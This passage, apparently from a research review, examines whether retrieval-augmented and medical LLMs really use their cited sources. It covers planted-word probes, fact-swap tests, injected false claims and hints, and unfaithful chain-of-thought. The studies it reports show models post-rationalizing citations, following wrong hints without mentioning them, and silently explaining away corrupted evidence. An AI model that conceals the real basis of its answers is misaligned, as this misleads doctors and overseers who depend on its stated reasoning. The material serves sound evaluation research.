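The often-quoted "up to 57%" is therefore the rate in the condition where the model switched most often. It also seems to count only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. These were 63% to 70% of the total, so the rate across all cases would be roughly 36% to 40%. The prompt may also have raised the rate, because it had the model write an answer without citations before writing one with them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the 57% as a figure for current RAG systems in general, but a result from one model under one condition can't establish that.

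An experiment in van Dort and Heuss's *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) suggests why a few words can lead a model to cite a document. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which changed the model's tendency to cite. Early layers matched a name in the question, such as "Uganda", with the same name in the document, and the decision to cite depended heavily on that match. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Citing may therefore run in parallel with producing the answer, at least in this small model with one-sentence documents.

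### Subtracting a control

A model might cite the altered document even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control, which is the same input with the planted words taken out:

attributable rate = *P*(cite | planted) − *P*(cite | control).

They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and planted four words from each claim. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

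The table shows their results on Natural Questions (NQ), the set that Wallat and colleagues had used.

| Where the words went | What counted as citing | Planted | Control | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage the answer didn't cite | A citation for the same claim | 52/371 | 0/371 | 14.0% |
| A passage from another question | A citation for the same claim | 40/371 | 0/371 | 10.8% |
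| A passage cited for another sentence | A citation anywhere in the answer | 58/69 | 69/69 | −15.9% |
| A passage cited for another sentence | A citation for the same claim | 9/69 | 0/69 | 13.0% |

The control in the top row has to be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always picks its most probable token, so it gives its original answer again. The researchers had chosen a passage that the model didn't cite for that claim in the original answer. The whole 14.0% is therefore due to the planted words.

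The third row shows why the raw rate needs a control. The researchers had picked passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, so the control rate is 100%. Planting the words made some of those citations disappear, which left a raw rate of 58/69, or 84%. Without the control, that rate could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the same claim fixes the problem and gives 13.0%.

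This correction doesn't refute the 57%. Wallat and colleagues counted citations for the same statement, and the control for relevant but uncited documents should be close to zero in their experiment too. The gap between 57% and 14% more likely comes from differences in model, prompt and counting method. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. They found that the words often reappear even when they aren't planted, because the model wrote them in the first place.

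A model may also move its citation because it is following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words after planting. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked by hand how often it applies. The probe is good evidence that matching words can determine where a citation goes, but it doesn't show that the answer itself came from memory.

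### Rewards for right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to give correct answers makes it cite more faithfully. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, using rewards based mainly on the final answer. All four models received the same five passages for each question. The table gives the attributable rate for words planted in an uncited passage. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

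| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents cited more faithfully than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was a worse result for R-Search on RAGTruth, where its rate was 3.0 points higher than the base model's (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

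The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On NQ, 7 points is half of the base model's rate, so the study could have missed a modest improvement from training. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searching to keep the evidence the same, so the result may not hold when the agents search for themselves. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the base model, possibly because it would normally have searched again.

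The result is consistent with the rewards, which give a right answer full credit whatever it cites. It is also compatible with the rise in unsupported claims that Chen and colleagues saw after answer-only training, because Khan and Bhuyan measured where citations move rather than whether the cited text supports the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest running the probe during training and penalising the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute and wouldn't need a model judge. But the planted words always come at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore the ends of passages instead of citing more faithfully. Varying their position would make that shortcut harder to learn.

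### Swapping the fact

The planting method tests where the citation goes. A researcher can test where the answer comes from by changing the fact in the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the new number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the old one, the number came from memory. They discarded cases where the model gave neither.

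In one example, the year the Seljuk Empire began was changed from 1037 to 1866. The model still answered 1037 and cited two passages that no longer supported that date. In another, the release of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, and the model answered 1967, which is wrong but shows that it relied on the passage.

Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the tested claims came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. The share of claims that came from memory also depended on how far the researchers moved the date.

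| Model | Moved 2–5 years | Moved 18–40 years | Moved 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |

Changing a value in the source by a large amount partly tests how implausible the new value is, since it is reasonable for a model to reject an iPhone from 1967. Small changes give a fairer test, though a model may still detect them. In about a quarter of its cases with the middle setting, Qwen2.5-14B reported both the false date and the true one, and warned that the source might be wrong. That is arguably the best possible response, but a test that only looks for one number or the other would miss it.

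Every copy of the fact had to be edited. At first the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Editing the titles too lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checkers were no better than chance at telling claims from memory apart from claims taken from the passages. The edited passages no longer contained the old number, so the claims from memory had no support, and a good checker should have rejected them. The small checkers they used apparently missed the change in the number, and a stronger judge might do better. Abbas and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes. That is true of ordinary post-rationalized citations, but it can't explain the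 result here because the edited passages didn't agree with the claims from memory.

A swap test can also miss reliance on memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the tested number without any passages for 220 of the claims. After the edit, it kept the remembered number for 29 of them and followed the passages for 191, even though they contradicted its memory. But before the edit, the passages and its memory agreed, so its original answers for those 191 claims could have come from either.

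### Why removing a passage can mislead

Deleting the cited passage and asking again is simpler than editing it. *The Deterministic Horizon* counts a citation as valid only if removing the passage changes the decision. That standard is too strict, because the model may reach the same answer from its training or from another passage.

Suppose passages A and B both give the right dose. The model answers correctly with both passages or with either one alone, but incorrectly with neither. A test that removes only one passage at a time would show no effect, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

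Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, separate two measures that help here. Let *a* be a model's accuracy under each condition:

- sufficiency = (*a*[key passages only] − *a*[no passages]) / (*a*[all passages] − *a*[no passages]);
- necessity = (*a*[all passages] − *a*[key passages removed]) / (*a*[all passages] − *a*[no passages]).

Suppose accuracy is 60% without passages, 80% with all of them, 78% with only the key ones and 79% with all but the key ones. Sufficiency is 18/20 = 0.9 and necessity is 1/20 = 0.05. The key passages contain nearly all the useful information, but the others repeat it. If accuracy is the same with and without passages, both formulas divide by zero and the test can't measure reliance.

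The researchers also trained models on some of the material they later supplied as passages. Standard methods for scoring each passage's influence then ranked the same passages quite differently. A low influence score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model learned its content during training.

### Medical tests

The planting and swapping studies used general questions, and no one seems to have repeated the planting probe on medical ones. The closest medical test comes from Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. They asked three commercial models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal, then removed or reversed the evidence.

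| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same with the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

In the bottom two rows, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reversed result. Always guessing that the trial succeeded would score 58.4% on the original results.

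Gemini followed the reversed abstracts 98% of the time, which shows that it used the abstracts it was given. A removal test alone could suggest that it hardly used them, because it still got 88% of the trials right with the abstract removed. This is the clearest reason to test with swapped evidence as well as deleted evidence.

The result is encouraging, but the task was easy. The abstract usually stated the outcome, the input contained no competing information, and the model answered with a single word and no citation. A model that follows one abstract this reliably could still attach the wrong citations to a long answer based on 16 passages.

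A removal test can still show how much documents matter across a test set. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, MedGemma 27B answered 43.3% of PubMedQA questions correctly without the relevant abstract and 74.7% with it, so at least 42% of its right answers with the abstract depended on it (31.4/74.7). The comparison can't show whether the model used the abstract for any particular one of the remaining right answers.

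In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave five open models 500 patient cases, hid different combinations of eight findings, and measured how strongly each model preferred a diagnosis to its closest alternative. Medical reviewers then judged 130 of the strongest effects and found 11 invalid. In some of these, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently made Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, seem more likely.

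Removing one finding at a time detected none of the 11 errors, and removing pairs detected four. The researchers had found all 11 by looking at combinations of up to three findings, so that method was guaranteed a perfect score. The failure of single removals is still informative, and they would probably fail with retrieved passages too, since passages often overlap.

Liao and colleagues also show why it helps to record the model's confidence as well as its answer. When they took a case of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, and removed the patient's family history of it, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same diagnosis with much less confidence. The history had influenced the model even though the answer didn't change.

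### A test for a working system

A builder can combine these methods into a routine test and apply it, for example, to a response with the claim that empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 14% and a citation to a passage with that figure.

1. Save the question, the prompt and all the retrieved passages. Turn off further searching, because a new search could bring back the original figure.
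2. Rerun the saved input several times without changes. This control shows how often the claim or its citation changes by chance.
3. Find every passage that gives the figure, including in titles, tables and summaries. Remove them all and rerun.
4. Put the passages back, change the figure to a plausible alternative such as 17% everywhere, and rerun.
5. Compare the new claim and citation with the originals.

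| Response after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 17%, citing the edited passage | The model relied on the passage |
| 14%, citing the edited passage | The figure came from memory and the citation is now false |
| 14%, with no citation | The figure came from memory, but the response doesn't credit a source for it |
| Both figures, with a warning | The model used the passage and noticed the conflict |
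| Neither figure | The test is inconclusive |

If the model gives no figure after step 3 and 17% after step 4, that is strong evidence that its answer depended on the source. If it still gives 14% after step 3 but changes to 17% after step 4, it can produce the original figure without the source but uses the source's figure when the two differ. The edited passages contain false medical information, so the test has to run on a separate copy of the system that no patient or doctor can reach.

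The same procedure works for a recommendation if the builder reverses the recommendation instead of changing a number, as Windisch and colleagues did. For a system that searches in rounds, it makes sense to test each intermediate answer, since the final step of a design like i-MedRAG never receives the passages. Testing about 300 claims would be enough to estimate a failure rate of 10% to within three or four percentage points.

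Running all these tests on every live response would be slow. Abbas and colleagues tried a faster signal that compares the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. It was better than chance, but at the rates they measured, fewer than half of its warnings would have been correct. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each generated word draws on each part of the input. With a medical model, withholding the 20% of output with the weakest links to the source raised the share of faithful content in clinical summaries from 61.7% to 72.6%. This could help a doctor decide what to check, but it doesn't show that the answer depended on the source, because a model may attend to a passage while selecting a citation.

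### Testing the chain-of-thought

A rationale can also justify an answer that the model reached in some other way, whether or not the rationale cites anything. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three closed models for this on 100 MedQA questions, without retrieval. In separate tests, they removed the evidence listed in the model's output as the basis for its answer, moved the correct option, and added a hint.

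In the removal test, the model wrote at most five reasoning steps, each with an exact quote from the question. The researchers then replaced one quote at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again.

| Measure | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Average accuracy with one quote removed | 90% | 78% | 84% |
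| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that most of the stated steps didn't drive the answers. Removing a step did more harm than good for all three models, which is why accuracy fell. The paper concludes that removals helped more often than they hurt, but the bottom two rows are shares of very different totals. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so removals made about 4.6 right answers wrong on average (5% of 92) and about 2.5 wrong answers right (31% of 8). The same calculation gives a drop of 7 to 8 points for Claude, which agrees with the table in the paper's appendix but not with the one-point drop given in its main text.

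The first conclusion is also weaker than it looks. The researchers removed text from the question, not from the reasoning, and a case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. When the words "recurrent bacterial infections" are removed, the next sentence still mentions his bacterial infections, and the other clues remain. A doctor who had used all the clues would still give the same answer. The study also didn't have the models answer the unaltered questions again as a control, so some of the answers could have changed by chance.

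To test the effect of answer position, the researchers showed each model three solved examples in which option B was always correct. When the right answer to the test question was a different option, the models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. This doesn't show that their explanations were faithful, because the examples didn't bias the models towards B and there was no such bias for the explanations to mention.

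The hints had a much larger effect. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the question.

| Measure | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a correct hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the option in the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
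| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that a medical rationale can leave out the real reason for an answer. The changes are too large to be chance, and two of the models never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it just as often whether or not it did. The program that searched for mentions could have missed subtle ones, and a user who states the correct answer gives the model a strong cue. The models are from 2025, and the researchers examined the short explanations in the visible response, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning traces hide misleading cues.

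Another test is to alter the reasoning itself and see whether the answer follows. *RFEval* (2026) did this on general reasoning tasks by giving models faulty reasoning. A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its answers followed its stated reasoning (a correlation of 0.09, not significantly different from zero). A high exam score is therefore no reason to assume that a model's rationale explains its answer.

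### Does reliance matter if the source supports the claim?

A reader might reasonably not care where an answer came from, as long as the cited passage supports it. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the purpose of a citation as letting the reader find the source and check it. Doctors also answer from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and people still find the reference useful.

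This argument is sound when someone reads the source, the source is current, and nothing else in the collection contradicts it. Whether the answer depended on the source matters more when one of these conditions fails.

A model that learned an outdated dose in training can cite an old guideline that gives the same dose, and the citation will pass every check of whether the source supports the answer. Only a test that changes the documents would show that the model picks sources that match its answer instead of basing its answer on the evidence.

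Whether answers rely on the retrieved documents also matters to whoever maintains the system. If they do, replacing an outdated guideline will correct them. If they come from the model's training, the update may change only the citations, so an answer could cite the new guideline but give the old dose. Knowing where an answer came from also helps find the cause of an error, because correcting a document won't fix a mistake that came from training.

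The appropriate test depends on what the explanation is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues this using the notices banks send to people they refuse credit, where the notice's purpose and the disclosure rules both affect what a faithful explanation must contain. In medicine, a link offered as further reading only needs to be accurate and relevant. But saying that the system recommends a drug *because of* a certain trial is a claim about the system itself, and the trial's support for the drug isn't enough to justify that claim.

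It is acceptable for a doctor to find a reference after reaching an answer, partly because a good doctor would reconsider if the reference disagreed. Similarly, whether a medical system's answer began in memory may matter less than whether it would change if the evidence did. A swap test measures this directly, even when it can't establish where the original answer came from.

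## Testing with false or misleading evidence

In a swap test, a model does well if it adopts the altered figure. But following the document is dangerous when it contains a real error, because the model will repeat the error and cite it. Guidelines go out of date, websites publish false information, and doctors can copy an old misdiagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. A medical system therefore also needs tests for reasoning that follows its source too readily, the opposite of post-rationalization.

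### Trials of hammers and mustard gas

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with absurd evidence. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 of the treatment comparisons that Polzak and colleagues took from Cochrane reviews. GPT-5-mini replaced the treatment throughout each question and its trials and left the rest of the text unchanged.

| Replacement | Examples |
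|---|---|
| An invented word | blirbex, blazik |
| A real treatment for something else | penicillin, insulin, liver transplantation |
| An everyday object | hammer, SIM card, bowling ball |
| A toxic or illegal substance | mustard gas, heroin, cocaine (toxic dose) |

GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic versions, which left 809 altered records. In one altered record, children with ear infections received a hammer, acetaminophen or a placebo. After 48 hours, 7% of the hammer group still had pain, compared with 25% of the placebo group.

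Nine models answered the questions, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and a small medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. They could choose "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". Mo and colleagues measured how often the models chose "uncertain", along with their evidence adherence:

evidence adherence = (answers that match the reviewers' conclusion about the original treatment) / (all answers).

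Suppose reviewers concluded that ibuprofen relieves more pain than a placebo. If the trials are altered to replace ibuprofen with a hammer, a model that reaches the same conclusion about the hammer has adhered to the evidence. High adherence is good when the trials are real but worrying when they are absurd. Models also misread real trials, as Polzak and colleagues found, so the adherence rate on altered trials should be compared with the rate on the originals.

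The models adhered to the altered trials about as closely as to the real ones. Without any trials, they often chose "uncertain" for the altered treatments, but they chose it much less often with the altered trials in the input. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, adding evidence reduced the probability of "uncertain" to almost zero before the model had written anything. The reasoning version of the same model was an exception and became slightly more likely to choose "uncertain".

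Telling the models to act as experienced clinicians made no difference. A sceptical prompt helped a little. It told them to question the plausibility of claims and lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible. Even with that prompt, each model's average rate of choosing "uncertain" was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered trials than for the originals. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and HuatuoGPT's medical training didn't help either.

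Some of this behaviour is defensible. Accepting an invented word is reasonable, since the name of a new drug also looks invented. The questions were about what the studies showed, and the hammer group in the altered ear-infection trial did have less pain. The prompt defined "uncertain" to cover imprecise or missing data but not absurd treatments, so no option fitted for a model that treated "hammer" as a misprint. The lack of a warning is much harder to defend, because the models also wrote an explanation and could have included a warning in it.

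### Noticing the absurdity and explaining it away

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the models' written reasoning by whether it recognised that something was wrong.

| Awareness | What one model wrote |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Cocaine is toxic and wouldn't be part of HIV treatment, so the article may be unreliable |
| Implicit | "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material |
| None | A plan to subtract the result in the standard group from the result in the "ladder" group |

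Once the models had evidence, their outputs almost never explicitly acknowledged a problem. For toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs showed no awareness of one. Outputs were most likely to acknowledge a problem when the treatment was an everyday object, but the rate of "uncertain" answers rose little in these cases, apparently because the models found an innocent interpretation and continued.

In the hammer trial, for example, HuatuoGPT called the hammer "the clear winner", while Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", correctly guessing the drug that the researchers had removed. In a working system, such a guess would hide a corrupted document from the people who need to fix it. The judge also missed 5 of the 19 implicit cases in a human-labelled sample, so this kind of silent repair may be more common than reported.

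Removing the documents doesn't make the answers safe. GPT-5-mini was asked, without any evidence, whether sarin, a nerve agent, improved patients' health more than support for self-management. It described the results of a comparison it had never been given. When asked about mustard gas and HIV, it answered about zidovudine, a real HIV drug, without mentioning the change.

Mo and colleagues also looked for signs of this inside Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's internal representations of treatments from those of everyday objects, then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in an altered trial. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the word a treatment. This didn't happen when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials. The test covered one word in one small model, but it suggests that a coherent document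 can quickly override the meaning a model learned for a word in training.

### A single false claim

Real documents rarely give absurd medical advice. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used false claims that a reader might believe, such as a wrong threshold for a test or an invented reason not to give a drug. They attached these claims to 10,932 medical questions and tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

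| What the model received | Mean accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 71.1% | |
| One false claim for one wrong option | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| A false claim for every wrong option and a true claim for the right one | 70.5% | 18.7% |

In the bottom row, roughly 13 of every 100 questions went from right to wrong and nearly as many went from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed almost normal.

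A single false claim did far more damage than several false claims accompanied by a true one. This is a reason for a retrieval system not to rely on one passage, though irrelevant passages also do harm.

The effect of a false claim depended heavily on its supposed source. False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned 69.5% of right answers, and those with no stated source overturned 65.2%. Those attributed to the patient overturned only 18.5%. Retrieved passages usually read like the first two kinds, so a false one is likely to be persuasive.

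More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.4 lost 39.6% of its right answers to a single false claim without reasoning and 36.1% with medium reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the loss rose from 37.5% with minimal reasoning to 54.0% with medium reasoning.

A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 responses to misleading claims and judged that 34 (38%) were wrong, incorporated the false claim and could cause serious harm. Wrong answers made up 84% of the reviewed responses, well above the rate in the main experiment, so the 38% is not an estimate of how often such harm would occur. The panel also checked 89 of the test items and confirmed that the original answer was still right for 84%, so some apparent errors may be reasonable answers.

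### Fabricated evidence against a bare assertion

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence, or cue, on 8,627 of these questions. One was the fabricated clinical claim from MedMisBench, for example that revised guidelines have cut the duration required for a manic episode to five days. The other was an assertion with no medical content, such as "The correct answer is D." For each question, both cues pointed to the same wrong option.

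The experiment included R1-14B, a small open reasoning model; gpt-oss-120b, a larger open one; and GPT-5.4, whose reasoning trace OpenAI withholds. Uptake is the share of answers that matched the promoted wrong option. The two right-hand columns come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

| Model | Chose that option with no cue | Uptake of the fabricated claim | Uptake of the bare assertion | Response mentions the claim | Response mentions the assertion |
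|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 48% | 13% |

The assertion contained no evidence, yet every model followed it more often than the fabricated claim. One likely reason is that the assertion names an option, while the model has to work out which option a clinical claim favours. The source mattered here too. An assertion attributed to a guideline or another authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by 4.

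Some of these answers would have changed even without misleading evidence. When Linzmayer and Elhadad asked R1-14B the same questions again with no cue, 20.5% of its right answers became wrong, but only 5.2% moved to the option that the cues promoted. With the fabricated claim, 69.4% moved to that option. The claim clearly had an effect, but counting every right answer that became wrong would overstate it. For the same reason, the best figure from MedMisBench is probably the 45.4% of right answers that changed to the promoted option, rather than the 51.5% that changed to any wrong option.

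The two models with readable reasoning traces mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of them, much more often than in the visible responses. When the response didn't mention the cue, the model had still followed it in 61% to 88% of cases if it was an assertion, but in only 2% to 15% if it was a fabricated claim. A doctor who sees only the response would usually have no sign that an assertion had influenced it. Similarly, two of the three models in Afolabi and colleagues' study never mentioned the wrong hints they followed.

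But the figures for mentions are less reassuring than they look, because a response counts as mentioning the fabricated claim if it repeats the claim as fact, even if it never reveals that the claim came from the input. In the example about mania, a response that just states the five-day rule would count. A bare assertion has no content to repeat, so a response counts as mentioning it only if it refers to the assertion itself. Some of the difference in mentions between the two kinds of cue therefore comes from how a mention is defined.

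Linzmayer and Elhadad also studied traces that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the cue, to find out when it took hold:

1. They cut the trace off after a certain number of sentences.
2. They attached what was left to the same question without the cue.
3. The model finished the reasoning 30 times, and they counted how often it chose the promoted option.
4. They repeated this with cuts every four sentences.

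The question no longer contained the cue, so the pull towards the wrong option had to come from the reasoning already written. The probability of the wrong option typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through traces with fabricated claims, and 72% of the way through traces with bare assertions.

This suggests that a false claim shapes the argument from early on, while an assertion mostly affects the conclusion. If so, a reviewer might catch the assertion by looking for a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning, but an argument built on a false claim could look coherent throughout. The sample was only 40 traces from R1-14B, 20 for each cue, with no ordinary traces for comparison, and models may often settle on an answer late even without a cue.

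When GPT-4.1-mini looked for signs of outside influence, it caught 78% of misled decisions from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces at a 5% false-alarm rate, and at most 32% from any model's responses. Both figures are in-sample because the researchers used the same data to write GPT-4.1-mini's guidance.

### When the documents contradict each other

False claims written for a test are shorter and neater than real ones. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 pairs of real documents that give opposite answers to a health question, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. The documents average 2,347 words. For each pair, scientific evidence establishes which answer is right. The table shows how often four models gave the right answer.

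| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| The correct one | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| The incorrect one | 64.5% | 42.3% | 60.8% | 37.8% |
| Both, correct one first | 94.5% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 81.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 54.4% |

The right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would beat several of these scores. Reordering the same documents changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points. A system that ranks passages by relevance could therefore make a false passage more harmful just by placing it first.

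Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training, resisted incorrect documents much better than the original Llama model. But a Qwen model with similar training resisted them worse than the original Qwen model (41.5% vs. 54.7%), so medical training doesn't always improve resistance. These models are from 2025 or earlier.

Searches can also return conflicting research. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five open models answer questions about medicines from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. They report that answers from the most contradictory abstracts had 18.2% less word overlap with official patient leaflets than answers from the most similar abstracts. Their table gives a smaller average drop of about 13%. The average score was 0.131 with the most similar abstracts, 0.118 with the least contradictory and 0.114 with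 the most contradictory. Most of the drop can't be due to contradiction, because scores were nearly as low with abstracts chosen for agreeing with each other, probably because those abstracts were less relevant. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether medical advice is correct.

### Should the model follow its documents?

Windisch and colleagues reversed the results of cancer trials. It was a good sign when models followed the altered evidence, because this showed that they used what they read, but in MedCounterFact the same behaviour looks like a failure. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know when models should stop following the evidence they are given, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

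The case for following the documents is that retrieval is meant to correct outdated knowledge, and that a system told by its operator to use only the supplied documents should do so predictably. Treatments that seem implausible are also sometimes real. Mo and colleagues' prompt for generating toxic substances gives arsenic as an example of a poison, but arsenic trioxide is a standard treatment for one type of leukaemia, so a model that rejected every trial of a poison would wrongly reject trials of arsenic trioxide.

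The argument against accepting whatever a document says is that a competent clinician wouldn't do so. A doctor who read about a trial in which children received a hammer for earache would suspect a misprint and look for the original. Finding a lethal dose in a document would not excuse passing it on.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the system separates what a document reports from what the system itself recommends. It can report the document's result with an accurate citation and add that the result is probably an error. This response follows the source and warns the reader, but a test that records a single answer can't score both.

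What remains is a question of how often the documents are wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed rule works everywhere. Let π be the share of cases in which the document is right. If a method scores *S*₁ with right documents and *S*₀ with wrong ones, its overall score is

*S*(π) = π*S*₁ + (1 − π)*S*₀,

where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer scores zero. In their tests on general facts, methods that trusted the documents scored 64 to 72 with right documents and about −57 to −74 with wrong ones. For a method that scores 70 and −60, the break-even point is 60/130, so trusting the documents is better than staying silent if more than 46% of them are right. A well-kept collection of guidelines should be far above that, which supports trusting it by default. A search of the open web might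 not be.

The formula treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right one is good, which is too lenient on errors for medicine. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when *c* is 1 and 90% when *c* is 9.

### Ways of handling a conflict

Ordinary chain-of-thought helps very little when the retrieved documents are misleading. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared several prompts on 2,250 general-knowledge questions whose documents they had altered. The most elaborate prompt has the model state the answer that the document implies, state its own answer, compare the two, find the claim responsible for any conflict, and then decide.

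| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 63.7% | 75.4% |
| Told to ignore implausible claims | 66.3% | not tested |
| Told to override documents that contradict established facts | 73.5% | not tested |
| States both answers, then resolves the conflict | 78.1% | 82.0% |

Gemini had also written the altered documents, which may have made them more likely to mislead it or easier for it to recognise. The improvement for Claude Opus is small. The researchers corrupted the written comparison to see whether the final answer changed. The effect was strong only for Gemini, so Claude's explanation of how it resolved a conflict may not be the real reason for its answer.

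Mo and colleagues tried a similar approach on medical evidence. They had two small models answer from memory, then gave them that answer along with the altered trials. In a separate test, another model flagged the implausible claims. Both methods made the two models slightly more cautious, but they still tended to accept the altered evidence. A general warning also has limited value. In MedMisBench, telling models that the added context might be false helped them keep 10 to 14 points more of their right answers, but they still lost many.

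Measuring how much a document changes the model's answer can reveal a conflict between the document and the model's memory, but not which is right. Pham Van and Tran found that this measure was higher for false documents than for true ones, but among false documents it was the same whether or not the model knew the right answer. Their system has the model write down what it knows several times, estimates how reliable each statement is, and produces one answer from the document and one from memory. It then chooses between them or abstains, using an estimate of how often the documents are right. With a Qwen model it scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative, but it didn't help when the model didn't know the facts. This makes it less useful for new drugs, which the model knows least about.

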